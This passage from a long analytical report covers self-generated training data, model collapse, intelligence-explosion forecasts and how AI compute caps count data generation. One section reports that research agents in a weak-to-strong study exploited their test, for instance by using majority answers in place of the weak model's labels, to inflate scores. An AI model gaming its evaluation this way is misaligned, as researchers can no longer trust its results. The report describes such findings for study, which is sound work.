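C is the number of attempts, R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the limit the curve approaches as C grows. M is the number of attempts at which the model is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how quickly it gets there. The fitted limit is 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. The limit for ordinary reinforcement learning is about 7 points below that of the guided version.

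According to this curve, unlimited compute would still leave nearly 1,100 targets unsolved. But the formula assumes a limit, so the fit can't show that one exists, only estimate where it is. Some of the remaining statements may be impossible because of translation errors, although GPT-5 mini removed the faulty ones it detected.

The guide's effect on the limit is small by the standard of Bailey and colleagues, who treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. Its effect on the problems is much clearer. Without the guide, over 80% of the proposer's statements ended in an either-or conclusion, compared with under 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver proved many more of these statements than of the guided ones, but they helped it less with the targets.

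The targets mattered more than the guide. When the proposer wrote problems without seeing the targets or using a guide, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, even though it had plenty of difficult problems to practise on. This weakens the hope that a model could choose its whole curriculum itself. A proposer that saw the targets but never learned, like the one in AlphaProof, helped, but the solver soon mastered most of the problems that proposer could write.

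People therefore had to choose the targets, build Lean and write the guide's instructions. Bailey and colleagues improved those instructions by looking for faults in the problems generated during a long test run. They expect that the guide would also have to learn before the method could solve the hardest problems. Outside formal mathematics, the proposer would also have to write an environment and a way of scoring attempts, which Lean already provides here.

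### Whether computation can add information

Plateaus like these could all be design faults that somebody will eventually fix. A more general argument holds that no closed loop can add information, however well people design it. It relies on a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. Suppose Y depends on X, and somebody computes Z from Y without looking at X again. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

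where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If X is the world, Y is the training data and Z is whatever a model generates after training, the generated data can't reveal more about the world than the original data did.

For example, suppose a shop's refund window is either 14, 30, 60 or 90 days, and nothing in a model's training makes any of these more likely than the others. Finding out which is right takes two bits of information, and the model has none. It could generate a million conversations about refunds, train on them, and learn to answer "30 days" every time, but it would still have only a one in four chance of being right.

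The value of a chess position is different because it follows from the rules. Somebody who knew the rules and had unlimited computing power could work out the result of perfect play from every position, and so would have nothing to learn. A real player can't calculate that far and has a great deal to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard theories of information don't account for this because they assume an observer with unlimited computation. By those theories, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since the game's rules and the training program are short. Yet its network came to contain megabytes of information about openings, tactics and strategy.

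Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for learners with limited computation. Take all the programs that can predict some data within a time limit T, and choose the one with the smallest total of

length of the program + average length of the data when the program encodes it

The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that the learner can extract. The second length measures what still looks random to the learner. Random characters have almost no epiplexity because no program predicts them well.

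One experiment tested the idea with rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. It used three simple rules, each of which updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Language models saw the starting row and had to predict the row after 48 updates. With the first rule, the models learned the pattern quickly and then had nothing left to learn. With the second, the results looked random and the models made no progress. With the third, the models kept improving as they got more compute. The three rules are about equally simple and take the same computation to run, but only the third produced data from which the models could learn much.

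Computation can create useful training data, but more computation doesn't guarantee that the data will be useful. For example, the either-or statements computed in Bailey and colleagues' experiment were hard but not very useful. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't mean the structure in the data will help with any particular task.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes a similar distinction with a search problem. A prize is in one of 1,024 closed boxes, so its location amounts to 10 bits of information. Opening half of the boxes reveals 5.5 bits on average, and opening all of them reveals all 10. The information was in the boxes from the start, but the searcher had to open them to get it. Self-play in chess is like opening boxes, but the shop's refund policy can't be found this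 way. The leap-day bug involves both kinds of information, since running the code reveals the crash but not which date the users want.

### When self-training leads to collapse

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety or accuracy that can happen when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. Zenil and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to work out when it happens. A successor that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output can at best become an exact copy, so there is no reason to expect improvement.

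In practice, the copy won't be exact, because each generation trains on a limited number of samples. Rare cases may be missing from the samples by chance, and later generations then can't recover them. With N samples per generation, the model loses an average of 1/N of its remaining variety each time. With 100 samples, about 37% of the original variety is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

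New outside data can prevent this. Suppose a fraction α of each update comes from the real distribution. The part of the original error that remains after t updates is

(1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁)

The error shrinks to zero if the fractions of outside data add up to an unlimited total, even if each fraction is smaller than the last. With fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 updates. With 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the fractions shrink too quickly, and half of the error never disappears. The number of samples per round also has to grow fast enough to keep random noise from overwhelming the correction.

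In this model, therefore, collapse happens only if each generation replaces its data with a limited sample of its own output and too little outside data arrives to correct it. A lab could avoid collapse even if the human share of its data shrank towards zero as generated data grew, as long as it didn't shrink too fast. Zenil and colleagues caution that this is a model of repeated sampling and doesn't describe neural network training in general. They also cite studies in which keeping old data, instead of replacing it, prevented the damage.

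Several real systems avoid collapse even though they generate nearly all of their own data. Zenil and colleagues name game-playing programs, theorem provers with a sound proof checker, and systems that rewrite programs and measure how fast they run. In each, something other than the model's own output decides which attempts succeed. R-Zero is much more exposed to collapse because its answers come from the solver's own majority vote. But a checker doesn't guarantee lasting progress. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which uses Python to check its answers, is among the methods that Wang and colleagues compared.

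### Which work each result covers

The results differ so much partly because the experiments covered different kinds of work:

| Work | What determines the right answer | Result of continued training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | The rules | Stronger than any person |
| Formal proofs | Lean | Improvement for about 200 rounds, at a slowing rate |
| Small Python problems | Python | Better with one attempt, no clear gain with many |
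| Mathematics in ordinary language | The solver's majority vote, in R-Zero and R-Diverse | Improvement, then decline |
| Applying one company's policies | The company | No closed-loop test, and the model can't work out the policies |

Only the first two rows support the claim that a closed loop can keep improving over a long run, and the second needed targets that people had chosen. The failures in the third and fourth rows come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that a larger model would stop improving at the same point. R-Diverse also shows that a better design can postpone the decline. The data-processing inequality applies to the last row at any scale, because a larger model would have no more information about an unpublished policy.

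None of these runs tested agents that work through long tasks with many tools. The closest result is the self-play on real repositories by Wei and colleagues, which did well but lasted only 150 steps. Outside games and proofs, a long run probably has the best chance of success in software, because a computer can check whether code runs, how fast it is and whether it meets a human-written specification.

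A closed loop could teach office skills that transfer between companies. A customer-service agent could practise finding orders, reading a policy and calculating the refund it allows. Someone would then have to give the agent the company's actual policy, and the new version whenever it changed.

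## Whether the need for human input fades as AI improves

Current AI models need far more examples than a person does to learn a skill, which is a large part of why labs buy so many tasks. A new receptionist, for example, picks up a clinic's unwritten habits within a few weeks. Some people expect models to need fewer examples in the future, because AI systems will help invent better ways of learning. On this view, human input matters a great deal now but will matter much less later.

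The fullest case for it is the September 2026 essay in which Forethought expects three phases. Labs first scale up their models until AI matches human researchers at AI research, meaning a company would progress about as fast with only its AI systems as with only its people. The next phase is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of compute stays roughly constant. Finally, AI learns most other jobs from data about those jobs.

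As AI improves, a lab could run short of data in quantity, quality or coverage. A lab short on quantity needs more of the same data, such as more coding tasks at the current difficulty. A lab short on quality has data that cover the right skills but don't demonstrate them well enough. A lab short on coverage has no data for a particular skill. For example, it might have thousands of finished financial models but no record of how an expert builds one.

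Forethought concedes most about the first phase, which labs are in now. Labs have plenty of code to train on but little data that demonstrates research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running. If training on some research tasks doesn't help much with others, labs may have to build environments for most parts of a researcher's job, which could significantly delay the whole process.

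In the second phase, Forethought worries least about the quantity of data. Better software achieves the same ability with less compute and less data, and a lab can reuse one dataset in many experiments. But Forethought thinks a large part of the measured progress in software may have come from better data. Reed believes this too, and doubts that algorithms alone have made models much more efficient learners. So the argument depends mostly on whether data quality can keep rising.

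### Data better than any expert could supply

Forethought calls the best data that a lab can easily get from experts, or from things experts have made, the "human-quality ceiling". A recording of a leading researcher designing an experiment is near the ceiling, and so is an environment where an agent must rebuild a complicated program that people wrote. Labs have improved their data so far by moving towards this ceiling, first by filtering out bad text and later by hiring better experts.

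Above the ceiling, a model has no demonstrations to copy. It would have to think about a problem for a long time, produce a better demonstration than any it had seen, and train its successor to do as well without thinking for as long. This is search distillation again, with reasoning in place of tree search. The environments would also have to teach agents to write better software than anyone has written.

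Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Experts already set tasks that they can check but couldn't do themselves, and a successful attempt at one is beyond the experts' own ability.

If this is right, good data will depend more on compute as AI improves, because long reasoning by AI will replace work that now takes an expert's time. Writing demonstrations this way will take a lot of compute, which is the scarce input in a software intelligence explosion, so labs will have less of it left for experiments.

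The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Forethought points out that data in many areas are already close to the ceiling. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small. Progress above the ceiling could even accelerate more than the recent trend suggests. This would happen if data get gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling and no harder after that, because the recent trend would already include the growing difficulty. Forethought thinks a single jump in difficulty at the ceiling is more likely.

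### Techniques that nobody has explained

AI systems know today's research methods well because people have written so much about them. A model learns about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs as well as from the original paper. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist about the new design. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough for a model that needs many examples, so AI might match people on the old methods but fall behind them on its own inventions.

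Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". A lab can have models generate a large and varied set of examples that use the new technique, or it can stick to familiar methods and give up some promising new ones. Either choice slows progress. The tax should disappear once AI learns as efficiently as people do. After that, AI may have the advantage, because thousands of copies could practise a new technique at once.

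### A constant handicap or a growing one

Forethought's main claim is that these problems will slow an intelligence explosion but won't stop it from accelerating. Losing human data makes it harder to get from human-level AI to something better, but it makes the next step harder by about the same factor. In Forethought's example, the first step goes from four months to six and the second from one month to six weeks, so the second is still much shorter.

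The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the factor staying the same. Suppose that three steps would take 12, 6 and 3 months without any data problem:

| | No handicap | Always 1.5 times | 1.5 times, growing by half each step | 1.5 times, doubling each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 12 months | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Second step | 6 months | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Third step | 3 months | 4.5 | 10.1 | 18 |
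| Total | 21 months | 31.5 | 41.6 | 54 |

Suppose each step would take a fraction s of the time of the one before without the handicap, and the handicap grows by a factor g per step. Each step then takes s × g times as long as the last, so progress accelerates as long as s × g is below 1. In the table s is one half, so the handicap has to double every step to cancel the acceleration. That is a demanding condition, because the handicap would be 24-fold by the fifth step. A handicap that grows by only half each step would still make the three steps take about twice as long as they would with no handicap.

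The first column assumes that progress would accelerate. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argued that it could, if AI research feeds back into itself strongly enough to overcome diminishing returns. The usual measure is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that limited compute cuts the effective r about threefold, to below 1. In that case the steps would get longer even with perfect data. The post calls for experiments that separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, which would also help settle how much Forethought's ceiling matters.

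If the handicap grows, the most likely reason is that AI work becomes harder to check. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns about this problem in AI-made research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. Optimisation pressure tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and some results may rest on arguments that people can't evaluate. AI reviewers may not solve this, since models with similar training tend to make the same errors, as the panels of judges described earlier did.

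Much AI research is easier to check than this. For example, a lab can test whether a new training method reaches the same accuracy with half the compute by running it. A roughly constant handicap seems plausible for work like that, but less so for deciding which problems to work on or whether a benchmark still measures anything useful, because no quick experiment settles those questions.

### Whether models can supply research judgment

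Research by AI agents offers a partial test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work on an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of a performance gap that it closed:

gap recovered = (method's score − weak model's score) ÷ (fully supervised score − weak model's score)

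The fully supervised score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the fully supervised model 80%, a method that reaches 65% recovers a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. Several succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

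Human input still affected the result. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different starting direction, the agents improved faster and ended with better results. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, much as models did when they wrote tasks without a seed.

People also built the test, and the agents exploited it where they could. In a mathematics version, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it didn't need the weak model's labels. In a coding version, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often correct. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made the cheating worse, but Wen and colleagues found that no practical limit on submissions prevented it.

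The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another method failed on code. When the researchers tried one leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they set up this trial badly. Still, the agents' ideas tended to depend on features of the data and models they had used to find them.

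A follow-up in August 2026 went better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose training methods and training data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, and that the fixes also worked on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that models can make useful training data when they have something reliable to measure it against. However, the benchmarks already existed, and Wen and colleagues conclude from their own study that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations.

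Both studies gave the agents a score to improve, and Wen and colleagues say most alignment research has no such score. The results don't show whether agents could decide which problems are worth working on, or judge a finding that no benchmark measures.

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects that if current trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace human researchers as a source of new ideas. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bases this forecast on the overall trend across many benchmarks, though he accepts that each one is flawed.

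### Skills that nobody has recorded

Reed thinks even a thousandfold improvement in learning efficiency won't help with most work, because there is no relevant data to learn from. The internet is full of writing about business deals and negotiations, but it rarely includes the steps people took. Reed compares training a model on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. His example is the board game Dominion, which Claude plays poorly even though it can write convincing strategy advice.

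Code differs from most other work because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, labs would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to bring coding models to their current level. He thinks most other work is in that position now, with no comparable online record to train on.

He also doubts that AI systems in a data centre could tell whether they were improving at work they didn't yet understand. Even in coding, he says, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench. And some facts don't exist until somebody acts. For example, a clinic can only find out how many owners would pay for evening appointments by offering some.

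Dwarkesh Patel's objection is about how models learn now. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that reinforcement learning needs a model that already has some chance of success, so labs must first supply expert examples in every field. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He also calculates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times the roughly 200 million that a person hears and reads before adulthood.

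Larger models wouldn't close that gap. Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When a lab splits its compute optimally between N and D, the middle term is about 0.82 times the last one. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the last could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the error. The lab could then use about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten, which is far less than 50,000.

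Patel concludes that people must learn in a fundamentally different way from AI models. This is less of a problem for Forethought than it first appears, because Forethought is also counting on a new way of learning. Patel leaves the question of whether automated researchers can find one for a later essay. He also accepts that wasteful training can be worthwhile for common office tasks, since a lab trains a model once and then uses it billions of times.

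### Whether a better way of learning would transfer

Forethought argues that learning algorithms generalise well, though it accepts the sceptics' common point that trained networks generalise badly. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images and sound. Human brains evolved to help people hunt, and people now use them for physics.

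A lab could test for this directly by developing a learning method on code and mathematics, then seeing how quickly the method learns a video game, specialist accounting software or a hard-to-use government database. Forethought argues that if the method could learn all of these, it could probably learn ordinary jobs too. Reed doubts such a test would work without real problems.

The examples support Forethought's claim about transfer, but they don't show that an efficient method exists. AlphaZero needed a huge amount of new data for every game, all of it generated using the game's exact rules. The human brain is better evidence, because people learn new jobs from a few messy examples. This proves that such learning is possible, but it doesn't show how soon AI systems could invent it.

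One reader of the Forethought essay replied that acceleration may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people, because good research taste has to keep up with a changing field. If so, AI would have to become that efficient before the explosion could begin. Forethought expects AI to get by in the meantime through constant checking, long reasoning and sheer numbers, while people still do the parts for which data are scarce.

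### How long it would take to collect the missing data

Even an efficient learner would need some examples from each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, a lab would have over 300 years of experience within four months. Transformer reports Reed's reply that even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, a lab would still need months of recordings to begin. He thinks the first attempt would fail, and that working out how to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He expects such delays to add several years.

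Companies may also refuse to share their records because a rival could use an AI trained on them. Forethought thinks that AI developers could pay more than the records are worth to their owners, or train a separate model that only the owner may use. But it acknowledges that bargaining can fail even when everyone could gain. In its example, three sandwich companies earn $1 each. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the company that held out could demand $4 of that. In a three-way sale, at least one company would get $3 or less, so it would do better by holding out. If several companies reason this way, there may be no deal. Forethought still expects competition to gradually reduce companies' resistance, and guesses that AI will learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

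Waiting for data affects acceleration differently from a constant handicap. Suppose each step needed three months to collect new recordings, which more compute could not shorten, plus other work that took 12, 6, 3 and then 1.5 months. The steps would last 15, 9, 6 and 4.5 months. Progress would still speed up, but no step could take less than three months, and by the fourth step two thirds of the time would be spent waiting for data. If the first two attempts at collection failed in every step, the minimum would be nine months.

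Software research may avoid most of this delay, because a lab can watch its own researchers and run its own experiments. Making chips, treating patients and running companies happen outside the lab, so the waiting could soon take longer than the computing in those fields.

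## What a compute cap would and would not limit

A lab uses compute to write environments, screen them and train on them. A legal limit on training compute could cover all three uses or only the training. The EU, California and New York have passed laws with compute thresholds, but these laws place extra duties on developers that cross a threshold and don't limit how much compute they use.

### Reporting thresholds and true caps

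The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as the model is in use. The developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission then decides.

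California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report on each new model of this size when they deploy it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act will use the same threshold from January 2027. The law firm Cooley says in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the original version banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed the ban in March 2026. Large developers will still have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop or run a model above the threshold in the state, which is closer to registration than to a limit.

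The true caps are proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, only four of which specify thresholds. One would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷, so the loosest caps are a thousand times higher than the strictest.

The strictest proposed cap comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Monitoring would start at 10²² FLOP, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips can perform in about a week. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes one of the looser caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He would ban training above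 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

### Which computations count

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports disagreement about whether a threshold should count pre-training alone or also the compute for improving a model afterwards and for running it. The laws and proposals differ on this too:

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect above it | What the count includes |
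|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks | Pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data, including discarded samples |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish and report | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Register, publish and report | The same as SB 53 |
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | Ban | Training, with a separate limit of 10²³ on further training of older models |
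| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban | Training, preparing data for fine-tuning, and training any larger model that supplied data |

The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Under the Commission's guidelines, compute used to generate data that are later discarded also counts. In their example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Public synthetic data are exempt because a developer may be unable to tell them apart from other public data.

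This rule fits trajectories better than environments, because a model trained with reinforcement learning may never see the environment's code. But the Commission's general principle is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Writing an environment contributes to them, so the compute used to write it should probably count. If a model writes 20 environments and the lab keeps one, the compute used to write the other 19 should count too.

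Screening is harder to classify. The guidelines exempt "purely diagnostic processes" such as model evaluations. A lab that runs 64 attempts at a task to decide whether to train on it is selecting data, much like the developer who picks ten samples out of 100. But the attempts also measure how good the model is, so the lab could record them as an evaluation. In the example below, whether screening counts affects far more compute than whether writing environments counts.

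The Commission also exempts the compute used to train reward models. A lab could therefore train a better model to grade its agents' work, as DeepSeek did for mathematical proofs, without counting that compute toward the agent's total. Failed experiments in data generation are exempt too if the developer discards the results and only its staff learn from them.

SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. Its compute count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Reinforcement learning includes rollouts, the attempts a model makes at tasks during training, so these presumably count. The law leaves open whether attempts the lab ran beforehand to choose those tasks also count. The amended RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, has the same wording.

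According to the legal news site JD Supra, New York's original law covered smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The March amendment removed this clause. Such a model now falls under the law only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

Aguirre's count is the most complete. It includes the computation "to prepare any data used in fine-tuning" and the training of any larger model that supplied data. The *Keep the Future Human* website gives the method, which is to trace every computation that could have affected a model's output. If one of those computations relied on another model's output, the count also includes that model's computations, traced the same way. The tracing stops "where a human has provided a significant change to the input".

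That stopping point could matter a lot for environments. Suppose a model drafts a task about the leap-day bug, and an engineer rewrites the instruction and corrects the test. If her changes are significant, the compute used for the draft would not count toward the cap. At Mechanize, coding agents already write most of the code for each task and an engineer decides what to change, so much of the agents' compute might not count. Whoever enforced the cap would have to decide how much editing is significant, and labs would have a reason to add a little human editing to everything.

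### A million environments under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

Take a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, and a model that uses 10¹¹ (100 billion) parameters for each token. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

2 × 10¹¹ = 200 billion FLOP per token

The whole cap is then enough to generate 5 trillion tokens. Wu and colleagues needed an average of about 25,000 tokens per environment across their methods. At that rate, a million environments would take 25 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the cap.

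Screening takes much more. Erdil and colleagues give figures of 64 attempts of 100,000 tokens each for a demanding task in 2025. At that rate, screening a million environments would take 6.4 trillion tokens, or 128% of the cap.

Training also needs 64 new attempts at each task, then a model update based on them. The Commission estimates training compute at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Generating the attempts adds 2 FLOP, for a total of 8, so training on an environment once takes four times as much compute as screening it.

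| Share of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap | 10,000 environments | 1 million environments |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Screening, 64 attempts each | 1.3% | 128% |
| Training, 64 new attempts each | 5.1% | 512% |

The cap therefore limits how many environments a lab can use, whoever made them. Training on a task written by an expert takes as much compute as training on a generated one, if the attempts are the same length. A lab that spent the entire cap on reinforcement learning could train once on about 195,000 environments, but it needs most of its compute for pre-training.

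Suppose instead that the lab has 10²³ FLOP for everything to do with environments, a tenth of the cap. The number it can train on then depends on what the cap counts and on how many candidates turn out to be usable:

| Usable candidates | Cap counts only training | Cap also counts writing and screening |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19,500 | 15,600 |
| One in three | 19,500 | 11,100 |
| One in 20 | 19,500 | 3,200 |

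Counting generation toward the cap makes little difference if nearly every candidate is usable, but cuts the number of environments to a sixth if few are. Screening takes the most compute for tasks that the model rarely solves and for verifiers that often fail, so such a cap would mainly restrict the search for hard tasks. It would also give labs a reason to pay experts to write tasks, since fewer of those would probably be discarded.

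These figures are rough because they leave out the extra computation that long attempts need as the model refers back to earlier text, and the ordinary processors that run the containers. They also treat reading a given amount of text as taking as much compute as writing it. They assume full screening, but a lab that stopped after eight attempts per environment could check all million environments with 16% of the cap. It could also skip separate screening and train on whatever attempts it has, discarding groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Generating those attempts would then be part of the reinforcement learning run, which SB 53 counts.

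The percentages in the table also depend on the size of the model. Under a 10²⁴ cap, a model with 10¹¹ active parameters could train on at most 1.7 trillion tokens in total, whereas the Commission's guidelines mention a model with 3.8 billion parameters that trained on 3.3 trillion. A lab under this cap would probably choose a smaller model. With a tenth as many active parameters, every percentage would be a tenth as large.

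The height of the cap matters most. Under Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, screening the original million environments would use 0.13% of the cap, and training on them would use 0.5%. Larger models and longer attempts would raise those shares, but a cap that high would hardly restrict making environments today, whether or not it counted generation.

### Ways around the count

A chip does the same calculations when a model writes a training task as when the model answers a customer. A lab could therefore generate data in the data centres that serve its customers and record the work as ordinary use. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, produced for the European Commission, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs. Data generation is probably even harder to verify, because inspectors would have to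 know what the lab later did with the output.

A speed limit on running models wouldn't prevent this. At Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a lab could screen the million environments in about three and a half hours. Speed limits restrict how much a lab can run at once, but a lab can accumulate environments over months.

Transformer reports on research that found labs use most of their research and development compute to produce data and run internal experiments. A cap on final training runs alone would leave that compute unrestricted.

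Labs could also stockpile environments before a cap takes effect. A country that wanted to count the compute used to make them would need records that labs had not been required to keep. Tracking is awkward even after the cap, because a lab may generate data long before it knows which model will train on it.

Buying data raises a similar difficulty. As worded, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to make non-public synthetic data, no matter who made it. But a lab that buys tasks may not know how much compute the vendor used, and vendors such as Mercor run AI models on a large scale. The guidelines also exempt public data, so a lab that published its environments could apparently leave out the compute used to make them, although its rivals could then use them too.

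Screening compute is hard to count when environments are reused, because caps apply to each model separately. Suppose a lab screens 10,000 environments once and trains ten models on them. Adding the screening compute to every model's total counts it ten times, while adding it only to the first model's total leaves it out of the other nine. Under either rule, the lab can train as many models as it can afford, and each can write better tasks for the next.

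Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who builds a new model from an old model's weights counts the compute that produced those weights. If the old model instead writes training data for the new one, the developer counts the compute for writing the data but not for training the old model. Suppose a model that took 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train writes data for a new model that takes 3 × 10²³. Aguirre's method adds the two figures and gets 1.2 × 10²⁴, which would exceed a cap of 10²⁴. The Commission's method gives 3 × 10²³ plus the compute for writing the data, which could be far below the cap.

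Generating training data with a stronger model takes little compute. If each trajectory is 100,000 tokens long, a teacher with 10¹¹ active parameters could write 40,000 of them, as many as Agent-World's models imitated, using 0.08% of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. A teacher ten times larger would need 0.8%. Transformer reports that smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax trained on its models' outputs without permission.

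A cap on every lab in the world would also apply to future teacher models, but powerful models from before the cap would still exist. MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so its draft limits further training of those models to 10²³ FLOP. This prevents large improvements to an old model, but the model could still write tasks and trajectories for a new one, unless the agreement counted the old model's training compute toward the new model's total, as Aguirre does.

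The remaining gap in a compute cap is human work, because a FLOP count leaves out the week an engineer spends on a task. A lab that reaches the cap will have money left over, which it could spend on this work. At $2,000 each, 10,000 expert tasks would cost $20 million, a small sum for a leading lab. How much the lab gains from them depends on how well human work can substitute for compute.

### When more human data can't make up for a cap

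Economists describe how well one input replaces another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to human data, a lab that minimises its costs will raise the ratio of human data to compute by σ%. When σ is the same for all amounts, and both inputs have equal weight, output follows this formula:

output = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

C is compute, H is human-made data, and output is how capable the resulting agent is. All three start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula can't be evaluated directly, and output becomes √(C × H).

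With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2CH ÷ (C + H). If a cap holds compute at 1, ten times as much human data raises output to 1.82 and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Output never reaches 2, however much human data the lab buys. With σ = 2, a hundred times as much human data raises output to about 30, and output has no upper limit.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the human data | Limit with unlimited human data | Human data needed to offset a 90% cut in compute |
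|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 | About 410 times as much |
| 1 | 10 | None | 10 times as much |
| 2 | 30 | None | 2.8 times as much |

If the elasticity is below 1, output has a limit, but that limit can be far above current output. At 0.8, more human data could in principle raise output up to 16-fold, though a lab would need an enormous amount of data to get close.

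Equal weights give human data more influence than labs' spending suggests. If compute has 90% of the weight, which is closer to how labs spend, unlimited human data raises output by only 11% at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 2, offsetting a 90% cut in compute would take about 51 times as much human data, compared with 2.8 times under equal weights.

Erdil and colleagues call data and compute complements, which in this model means an elasticity of substitution below 1. If they are right, a cap would limit agents' progress even if labs spent all their spare money on experts. It would also reduce the value of each extra expert task, which is an odd implication for people who sell such tasks.

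Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for training tasks. The nearest evidence is a 2025 study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who used data on four AI labs from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well researchers' labour and research compute replace each other. In their basic model, the two were substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. When the model accounted for experiments on leading models needing more compute as those models grow, they were complements, with an elasticity below 1.

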